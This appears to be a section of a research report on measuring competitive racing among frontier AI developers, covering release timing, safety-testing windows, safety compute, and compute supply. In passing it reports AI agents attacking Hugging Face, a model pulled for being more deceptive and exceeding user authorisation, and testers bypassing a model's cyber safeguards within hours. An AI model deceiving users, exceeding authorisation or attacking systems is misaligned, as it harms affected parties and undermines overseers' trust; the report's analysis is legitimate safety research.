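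However, this counts models rather than companies, and OpenAI often replaced its own top-scoring model. By the same scores, OpenAI led from June 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. A company with no competitors could produce a median of seven weeks by releasing a better model that often.

Some changes of leader also depend on tiny differences in score. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 0.3 points higher, though the uncertainty range for each score spans more than 10 points. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks and models, which can change who led. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks from February 19 in an earlier edition of the index, but it never led in the edition used for the count of 17.

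The index can also miss the strongest models. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to approved partners in spring 2026. A developer's private lead could therefore last much longer than its public one.

In tug-of-war models of patent races, companies put in the most effort when they are close together, so frequent changes of leader may indicate conditions in which racing is likely. But two companies can also race hard for a year without the lead changing.

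### The gap between the leader and its followers

Epoch AI also measures how far models with published weights trail the best closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag increases to six months if the open model must have the higher score, with no allowance for uncertainty.

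An earlier Epoch AI study found that open models lagged the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models don't release everything they have. DeepSeek put its open model V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

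The lag for open models is a poor measure of how close the leader's nearest competitors are. In Epoch AI's June scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 6 points behind. The average gap for open models earlier in the year was 8 points.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that a small lead puts pressure on companies to keep improving, because they would struggle to hold a market advantage with an unchanged model. A small gap may therefore lead to racing. But the gap can also shrink because followers copy the leader, for example through distillation. Faster progress by everyone also shortens the lag, even when it comes only from better tools.

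### How often developers release models

Release dates in Epoch AI's data show how quickly companies now replace their main models. OpenAI released the six models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at intervals of 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days. Anthropic released versions of Claude Opus from May 2025 to May 2026 at intervals of 75, 111, 73, 70 and 42 days.

These intervals depend on what a company chooses to call a new model. If a developer splits six months of improvement into three releases instead of one, its intervals will be much shorter even though capability is advancing at the same speed.

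Better tools can also shorten them. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A developer with no rivals would have gained from that help too. Anthropic kept some details secret, which limited how precisely METR could describe the speedup.

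Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released new models between April 16 and April 24, 2026. But with so many companies releasing models so often, some releases will cluster by chance.

A rough test of racing is how often Anthropic's releases fall near OpenAI's. OpenAI's six models came out 52 days apart on average, so any given date had about a 13 percent chance of falling within three days of an OpenAI release. Two of the five Opus releases between August 2025 and May 2026 were that close. If the two companies' dates were unrelated, at least two of the five would still be that close about 14 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that either company times its launches around the other's, and counting different models would change the result.

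Even if developers respond to each other's launches, they may only be competing for attention. A company that holds a finished model for two weeks and releases it on the day of a rival's launch has not developed it any faster.

### Time for safety testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This reported motive makes the story better evidence of racing than testing time alone. OpenAI insisted that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests of nearly final models,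 according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

Documents from developers and testers show a less clear pattern. The table's figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen checked only some of it, but the list quotes a source for each figure.

| Model | Outside testers | Time before release |
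|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | People trying to make the model misbehave | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
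| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

*The figure for GPT-4o is inferred from the dates of the whole testing programme.*

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose between 2024 and 2025, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. But both figures for 2026 are well below the 20 business days deemed appropriate for most such tests in the European Union's code of practice. An American order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access up to 30 days, down from 90, before they release a model to other trusted partners, but this is voluntary, according to R&D World.

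GPT-4 is a poor starting point for a trend in how long outside testers have with a model. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's release, but miclchen found no statement of how long those experts had access. METR also tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and then seems to have had no special access for a while, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. A week of access is less than GPT-4's outside testers may have had, but more than many testers had in between.

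The number of days is also a poor measure of what testers can do with them. GPT-4o's testers started months before its release, yet Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* describes claims that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run its tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took only six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but Transformer reports that the institute couldn't verify the final version.

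Testing times can also fall for reasons unrelated to rivalry. Automated tests take less time, and a small update to a familiar model may need fewer of them. Suppose a developer's models gain 12 points a year. If it releases one model that year and tests it for 30 days, that is 2.5 days of testing per point. If it releases six and tests each for 8 days, that is 4 days per point. Each model's testing time is almost three quarters shorter, but the developer does more testing per point gained. It may still miss problems that take longer than 8 days to find.

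Some websites turn the Financial Times story into a percentage. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a page on a largely machine-written wiki, claims that OpenAI cut testing by more than 95 percent between GPT-4 and o3. Comparing six months with less than a week gives roughly that figure. Using OpenAI's figure of 15 days for METR's work on o3 gives 92 percent, and using METR's figure of three weeks gives 88 percent. All three calculations compare the whole testing period for GPT-4 with only part of the testing for o3, so none is a good estimate.

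The same wiki says the lag of open models fell from 16 months in 2024 to three months in 2025. But the three-month figure is Epoch AI's average for January 2023 to October 2025, so it can't show a fall within that period.

### Compute and staff for safety

The share of its resources that a developer devotes to safety seems like a more direct measure, but there is no reliable current figure for compute. The only numbers available are OpenAI's 2023 pledge and the assumptions in economic models. Staff numbers are no clearer, because companies would first have to agree on who counts as safety staff. For example, someone who trains a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

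Shares can also fall while safety work is growing. If a company has 100 of its 1,000 employees working on safety, and later has 150 of 3,000, the share has fallen from 10 to 5 percent even though the team has grown by half. If the new employees mostly sell products, the drop is not evidence either way about racing. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a larger share can even coincide with a greater chance of disaster.

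A more useful measure would be how much safety work a developer does for each gain in capability. As AI takes over more of that work, an outsider would need to count both compute and staff, because ten researchers directing thousands of AI agents may do more than a hundred researchers did a few years earlier.

### Published safety commitments

Several developers have published frameworks that describe which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these documents criterion by criterion. One framework got zero for testing frequency because it says only that the company "typically" repeats tests as a model nears or completes training. To score higher, it would have had to set a fixed interval between tests, measured in time or additional training compute.

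A score like this measures what a company has promised, and the company may do more or less than that. Changes to the documents are also hard to interpret. A developer may drop a rule because its rivals don't follow it, or because the rule turned out not to work. Interpreting Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy therefore requires examining the company's reasons more closely than a score allows. A clause that lets a developer relax its rules if its competitors do would be much better evidence of racing, since it explicitly mentions rivals.

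Commitments can also become stricter in a competitive market. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves well, and admits that this slows its releases. It made this change after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. A company with no rivals would have good reason to do the same after such an incident, so stricter rules don't prove that racing has eased.

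### Expert judgement

Researchers can also ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing what others wrote.

One of the 24 risks the experts considered was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states hurry to develop AI for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts rated the severity of this risk at 3.49 out of 5 on average and put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical and affordable precautions, the estimated chance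 fell to 7 percent, one of the largest falls for any risk.

These numbers measure how much harm experts expect from racing. If AI models become better at writing computer viruses, the expected harm from a careless release rises even if no developer is hurrying more than before. A single survey also can't show a trend. To measure racing, researchers could ask the same experts every year how many months later each developer would have released its latest model if it had no rivals. The answers would still be guesses, but they would be about how much developers hurry rather than how much harm might result.

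### Better tools or fear of a rival

Suppose developers A and B each release a model every three months, after two weeks of safety testing. They might do this because their tools have improved or because each fears falling behind the other. Lead turnover, the gap between them, release intervals and testing times could be the same in both cases.

If better tools are the reason, A can run every test it thinks worthwhile in two weeks. Another week of testing would cost it $10 million in delayed sales and find almost nothing.

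If fear is the reason, A would find more problems by testing for longer. Say the first week of testing prevents $100 million of expected losses to A, the second $50 million, the third $33 million, and week *n* $100 million divided by *n*. Each week of delay costs A $10 million in sales, plus another $40 million because customers leave for B's newer model. A stops after two weeks, because a third would cost $50 million and prevent only $33 million in losses. Without B, each week would cost only $10 million, and A would test for ten weeks.

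A developer's response to a rival's delay shows whether it was hurrying because of that rival or just had better tools, which the other indicators can't show. Suppose developer B announces that its next model will be eight weeks late. If its rival A has been hurrying because of B, A will test for the full ten weeks, since it can wait without losing customers to a newer model. If A just has better tools, it will release its model on time.

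Real responses to a rival's delay are harder to interpret. A company that badly wants to win may release on schedule to get further ahead, so keeping to a schedule doesn't prove that it isn't racing. A delay may also reveal a danger that both companies face. When OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, urged Anthropic to respond by holding back its next top models until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up. If Anthropic did wait, it could be because it felt less pressure or because OpenAI's findings made it worry about its own models.

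Delays that a developer doesn't choose are more useful for measuring racing, as long as they affect only one company. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July 1. This might have shown how OpenAI behaves when a competitor's model is unavailable. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, so OpenAI was no longer choosing its own timing freely.

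This test also requires knowing what a developer was planning before its rival's delay. Outside evaluators working inside the company could record the planned release date and list of tests, then check whether either changed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how long such evaluators could stay and when they could do their assessments. If they arrive only after a model is finished, they will be too late to record the original schedule.

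The table leaves out racing on spending, which none of these indicators captures.

| Indicator | Sense of racing | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover of the lead | Speed | Includes companies replacing their own models |
| Gap between leader and followers | Speed, indirectly | Shrinks when followers copy the leader |
| Release intervals | Speed | Get shorter when tools improve or companies split up releases |
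| Clusters of releases | Speed, indirectly | May result from chance or marketing |
| Time for safety testing | Less safety work | Ignores the quality of tests and the size of each capability step |
| Safety's share of compute and staff | Less safety work | Has no agreed definition and little public data |
| Published safety commitments | Less safety work | May differ from what companies do |
| Expert ratings of competitive dynamics | Speed and less safety work | Measure expected harm, not the amount of racing |
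| Response to a rival's delay | Speed and less safety work | Requires private schedules and a delay that affects only one company |

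## Compute supply and the pace of AI development since 2019

Developers have gained an enormous amount of compute over the same years in which AI has improved fastest. Compute could be driving racing, racing could be driving developers to buy compute, or something else could be causing both. It is also unclear whether compute has become abundant, because by 2026 there was far more of it but developers were turning customers away for lack of it.

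### How much compute has grown

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000 times in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. These rates suggest that the cost per operation has fallen about 30 percent a year, so most of the growth in compute has come from bigger budgets and only a small part from cheaper computing.

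Developers have also trained models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to these longer runs. It calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that developers may reach around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth rate.

The supply of new chips has grown more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

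The largest data centres have grown especially quickly. People often measure their computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. xAI's Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s when it opened in September 2024, and its successor, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site doubled every seven months after August 2024. The record for electrical power doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

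World totals of AI compute are a poor guide to how much AI developers have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran the systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show people, or served cloud customers. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million.

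Developers can therefore grow faster than the world's compute supply by taking compute from other users, but not forever. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, each could expand quickly only by taking compute from the other or by getting the world to build much more.

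Most of the money comes from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which build data centres for themselves and their customers. In January 2026, they expected to invest at least $640 billion together that year. By the end of October they expected $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

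### Cheaper to buy but more expensive to rent

Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers get per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses the performance listed on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads rarely reach, and it stops at the end of 2025.

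Rental prices have since risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected H100s to get cheaper, because Blackwell chips did the same work for less. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in making the market look busy. But companies' published price lists show the same trend. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon raised its price for reserving H100s by 15 percent between August and October 2026, and that a smaller provider, Runpod, raised its price by 21 percent.

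Prices have not risen for every chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised price of the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while that of the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Part of that rise comes from more powerful chips joining the newest group, so it overstates how much more expensive computing has become.

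The purchase price of computing can fall while rents rise. A company that bought Blackwell chips in 2025 got far more computing for its money than it would have two years earlier. But a company that ran short of compute in March 2026 and rented H100s paid 38 percent more than it would have in October 2025 for the same work. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute on long private contracts, so neither set of prices shows what they pay.

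### Why compute is still scarce

Demand has grown faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that global capacity to run AI models is growing 3.4-fold a year. Rough indicators of demand, such as the amount of text that Google's models process, are growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity almost triples every year.

Whether demand had already overtaken capacity depends on how people use the models. Epoch AI measured both in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. It estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second in answer to short requests, but only 500 million if each request came with a book-length document. It estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. There was probably enough compute for ordinary conversation,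 but perhaps not for AI agents that work through long files. Epoch AI calls all of these figures highly uncertain.

Chipmakers can't expand production quickly. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that electricity was the most common limit on new AI compute in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production became the tightest limit in 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Its chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and TSMC worries about being left with unused factories if the AI boom ends.

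Memory is in particularly short supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which moves data to the processor quickly and takes three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Only three large companies make it. They expanded after the pandemic, lost money when demand was lower than their orders had suggested, and cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, just before AI companies needed much more memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025. Epoch AI found that by May 2026, memory made up almost two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

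AI companies used to get more memory by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but little is left to gain this way. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Electricity still matters, because a data centre that uses a gigawatt takes about two years to build. CNAS points out that a power shortage can lead to a chip shortage. Companies that don't expect to have enough power order fewer chips, so chipmakers have less reason to build factories, and chips are scarce when the power arrives.

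Developers have responded to the shortage of compute by limiting how much customers can use their products. In March 2026, Anthropic tightened its limits on Claude use at busy times. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI limited use of its products and held back new features and models because it lacked compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal conversations were about which teams got compute. A shortage also makes it harder to spare chips for safety researchers.

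Shortages can also make racing look weaker than it is when it is measured by spending. In October, Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. That would count as less racing, although Microsoft apparently wanted the capacity as much as before. High prices have the opposite effect, because some of the extra spending only pays for more expensive memory.

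Compute has become more abundant in total, and until the end of 2025 it also became cheaper to buy, but it is still not available to every developer willing to pay the going price. According to SemiAnalysis, by early 2026 customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. Because this shortage has not ended, the record offers only limited evidence on whether ending it would reduce racing among developers.

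### Whether cheaper compute raises spending

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Economists call this a rebound effect. By the same argument, cheaper compute won't satisfy AI developers' demand, because they will find more uses for it and buy more.

The size of the rebound determines whether total spending rises or falls. If the price of compute halves and developers buy less than twice as much, they spend less. If they buy exactly twice as much, as in the basic Tullock contest, they spend the same, and if they buy more than that, they spend more.

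Epoch AI's chip sales data allow a rough comparison. The table adds up its quarterly figures, which cover all buyers of AI chips, not just developers.

| | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar (2023 = 1) | Computing power bought (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 2.3 | 11.9 |

*Spending is in 2025 dollars.*

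Buyers got about 12 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2023. Chips became cheaper, so each dollar bought a little over twice as much, and buyers spent five times as much rather than cutting back.

But the timing suggests that lower prices weren't the main reason for the increase. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, performance per dollar improved by only about 6 percent, while quarterly spending rose sevenfold, from $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion. Over the next six quarters, performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold, but spending rose only 2.2-fold, to $60.1 billion. If lower prices had been the main reason, spending should have grown faster in the second period than in the first.

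This comparison isn't decisive, because growth from a small base is easier and by 2025 buyers may have wanted more chips than factories could make. Still, the first period is hard to explain without some other cause, and the obvious one is that companies and investors had just come to believe, because of ChatGPT, that AI could make a lot of money.

The second period fits more than one explanation. Lower prices might have led buyers to spend 2.2 times as much. Or lower prices might have had no effect on spending, as the Tullock contest predicts, and the prospect of larger profits might have caused the whole increase. Total spending would be the same either way. Analysts could compare Bitcoin spending with the prize because anyone can calculate what miners earn. They can't do this for AI because much of the prize is profit that developers hope to make years from now.

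Efficiency gains in running models haven't ended the shortage either. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times, partly because chips had better memory and faster connections. Yet a month earlier, several companies had again raised the price of renting an H100. CNAS likewise concludes that demand has outweighed the savings from more efficient models.

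### How the pace of progress compares

If compute determined the pace of AI development, progress should have sped up when compute growth did. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models that don't reason this way improved by only 6 points a year.

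Training compute grew fivefold a year over the longer period, or about 2.3 doublings a year. If compute explained all the progress, each doubling would have added 6 points with reasoning models but only 2.6 points without them. The difference comes from a change in method, so compute alone can't explain the pace of progress.

The growth in chip sales doesn't match the acceleration well either, because it was fastest in 2023, a year or more before progress sped up. The new chips could still have contributed, since companies need time to install them and learn to use them, and reasoning models need a lot of compute. Epoch AI has little information about how much compute developers have used to train closed models since early 2025, so the training trend is least reliable for the years when progress was fastest.

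The speedup METR found at Anthropic is similarly hard to attribute to chips, because AI itself seems to have contributed to it. Developers with no rivals would also have adopted reasoning models, so faster progress alone isn't evidence of racing.

### Other causes of both trends

A growing market gives developers a reason to hurry and the money to buy chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says this kind of growth, and the funding that follows it, lets Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the rest of the industry. If the two companies also cut corners to win customers, compute and racing would rise together even though neither caused the other.

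Better algorithms are harder to separate from compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. But developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute the larger the model is. Dividing progress into a share from algorithms and a share from chips makes little sense, because each made the other more useful.

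Investors' confidence also affects both trends. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier they had $36 billion left over. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to raise a combined $180 billion from investors. If investors stopped providing this funding, developers would probably get less compute and release models more slowly. It could then look as though scarce compute had reduced racing, when the real cause was that people expected smaller rewards from AI.

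### Racing as the cause of the build-out

Racing can also lead developers to add compute. Meta, for example, has been spending heavily to catch up with the leading developers. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the tight supply and the roughly 30 percent rise in rental prices in early 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, rental companies then make the shortage worse by rushing to buy hardware before prices rise further, which itself pushes prices up.

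The investor Tunguz claims that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in the price of renting Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. If so, new models may raise demand for chips, which is the reverse of more chips leading to new models. The claim is weak evidence for this, because developers now release models so often that almost any price jump will be close to a release.

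Racing leads developers to buy more chips, so compute and racing can rise together even if compute reduces racing. Suppose a new rival enters the market, and developers respond by doubling their compute and cutting safety testing from 60 days to 40. The extra chips let them run more tests at once and ease some of the competitive pressure, so they restore 5 of the 20 days they cut. The extra compute has increased testing by 5 days, but an outsider who sees only that compute doubled and testing fell from 60 days to 45 could conclude that more compute means less testing.

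The 2026 shortage can mislead in the same way. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models compared earlier, the three intervals between releases that ended before December 2025, when H100s were cheap to rent, averaged 95 days. The seven that ended afterwards, when rents were mostly rising, averaged 49 days. The intervals more likely shortened because AI models became much better at programming around that time than because scarce compute makes developers hurry. Customers wanted more of the improved models, which used up the chips, and developers could use them to build the next model faster.

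### What a sound test would need

To find out how compute affects racing, researchers need a change in its supply that was unrelated to AI demand or competition between developers. The slump in the memory industry nearly meets this requirement. Memory companies cut their investment in 2023 and 2024 largely because they had misjudged demand after the pandemic, not because of anything AI developers did, and the cuts reduced the number of AI chips that could be made in 2026. Export controls are less suitable because governments impose them partly in response to how close a rival is.

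The memory shortage affected every developer while models improved and revenue rose sharply. Researchers have no unaffected developer to compare them with, so they can't tell how fast the industry would have moved if memory had been plentiful.

A shortage that hits only some developers would provide a comparison. In a hypothetical case, developers A and B both test each model for 30 days, and then a fire closes the factory that makes A's chips, while B uses a different supplier. A year later, A tests for 36 days and B for 32. Changes that reached both developers, such as better tools or nervous investors, should have affected them alike, so the fire seems to account for A's extra 4 days.

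Because A and B are rivals, the fire also affects B. If B tests for longer because A is no longer close behind, some of B's 2 extra days are a result of the fire, and the comparison underestimates the fire's effect. If B instead cuts its testing to pull further ahead, the comparison overestimates it. The fire changes who has compute as well as how much there is. In most models of racing, unequal compute and plentiful compute have different effects, so a shortage at one company can't show what would happen if compute became cheaper for everyone.

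To test how the total supply of compute affects racing, researchers would need several separate shortages and gluts, spread over enough years that they didn't all coincide with the same changes in technology and investment. Modern AI development has hardly lasted long enough to provide them.

Contracts can hide the effects of a shortage too. A developer that reserved its chips years in advance may barely notice a sudden price rise, and one that runs short can rent from a competitor. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to xAI, which also develops frontier models, for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Researchers would therefore need to know how much compute each developer could use, not just how many chips its usual suppliers delivered.

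Researchers would also need a measure of racing that doesn't change automatically with compute, which rules out release dates. The amount of safety work per step of capability would be better, as long as they counted work done by people separately from work that needs chips. A chip shortage that forces a safety team to cancel experiments reduces its work even if the developer is in no hurry.

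## Shortages, supply shocks and voluntary pauses

Industry totals can't show how fast developers would have moved with more or less compute. Individual cases are narrower, but the people involved often explained their decisions at the time. Some developers ran short of chips, and one suddenly seemed to get far more out of each chip than its rivals did. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately slowed down while the industry had more compute than ever. This section calls compute "abundant" when it is less rationed or when developers get more out of each chip. "Racing" mostly means speed here, because these cases include little information about safety work.

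### Who goes without when chips run short

When compute ran short in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI held back features and models, and Anthropic capped the use of Claude at busy times. In September 2026, OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was using so much compute. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, the company wanted to keep enough capacity for existing subscribers.

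Such a shortage delays products, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the pressure developers feel to hurry. If scarce compute had made Anthropic less eager to race, it would probably have moved chips from research to the customers it was turning away. Instead, most of its compute spending still went to development and internal use, even though customers would have paid for more. Anthropic may have had reasons unrelated to its rivals, since better models bring in more revenue later.

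The 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023 was for its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it the promised share. By then OpenAI had broken up the team, less than a year after announcing it.

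Growth should have made the promise easy to keep, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. By 2025, OpenAI had about 17 times as much compute as in 2023, so a fifth of the 2023 figure was only about 1.2 percent of its total. At that rate of growth, OpenAI could have supplied the whole amount from about seven weeks' worth of new chips. (The pledge may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make it larger.)

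The team was therefore short of compute mainly because OpenAI gave the new chips to other work. This is only one pledge at one company, but it suggests that safety teams don't automatically benefit when a developer's compute grows.

### Developers with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that companies probably couldn't make up for a tenfold compute gap and compete at the frontier.

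Better algorithms can reduce the compute a developer needs, but the richest developers can run more experiments to find them and pay researchers more. Poorer developers can also copy a leader's ideas, as several did after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. But leaders can copy poorer developers' ideas too, and even a developer that understood a new idea immediately might need three months to train a model that uses it.

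Distillation helps poorer developers more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a small model can't learn everything a larger one can do. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

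Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold. If the reduction is three- to fivefold, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to between two- and 3.3-fold. If compute doubles every six months, the implied lag falls from 20 months to between six and ten. Chinese models trail by about seven months, which is within that range, but the match may be a coincidence because the size of the reduction is little more than a guess.

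Many developers with little compute also publish their models' weights. Customers can then run the models on their own chips, which helps a developer that has few chips to spare. But companies also copy each other. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. Alibaba has recently shown signs of publishing less.

### Export controls in practice

American export controls are one reason Chinese developers have so few chips. The United States introduced broad restrictions in October 2022 and tightened them the following year. In April 2025 it also banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but reversed the ban within months.

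Smugglers have brought chips into China despite the controls. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten wrote that Chinese developers relied mainly on American chips bought before the controls or smuggled in through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The Institute for Progress projected that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. The agency that enforces the controls had about $50 million a year for this work.

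According to Astral Codex Ten, China is responding by accepting a lag of one or two years in AI models while it spends about a decade catching up in chip production. Meanwhile, it hopes to gain an advantage by using AI in factories, robots and weapons sooner than the United States does. The chip shortage has therefore pushed some of the competition into areas that need less compute.

The controls may also make the race more hostile. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links them to a belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. If Beijing comes to share this belief, each country has more reason to hurry, and perhaps even to attack the other's data centres. By this argument, restricting a rival's compute can make both countries value winning more. The essay also blames the controls for damaging cooperation on AI safety, which both countries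 would need in order to slow down together.

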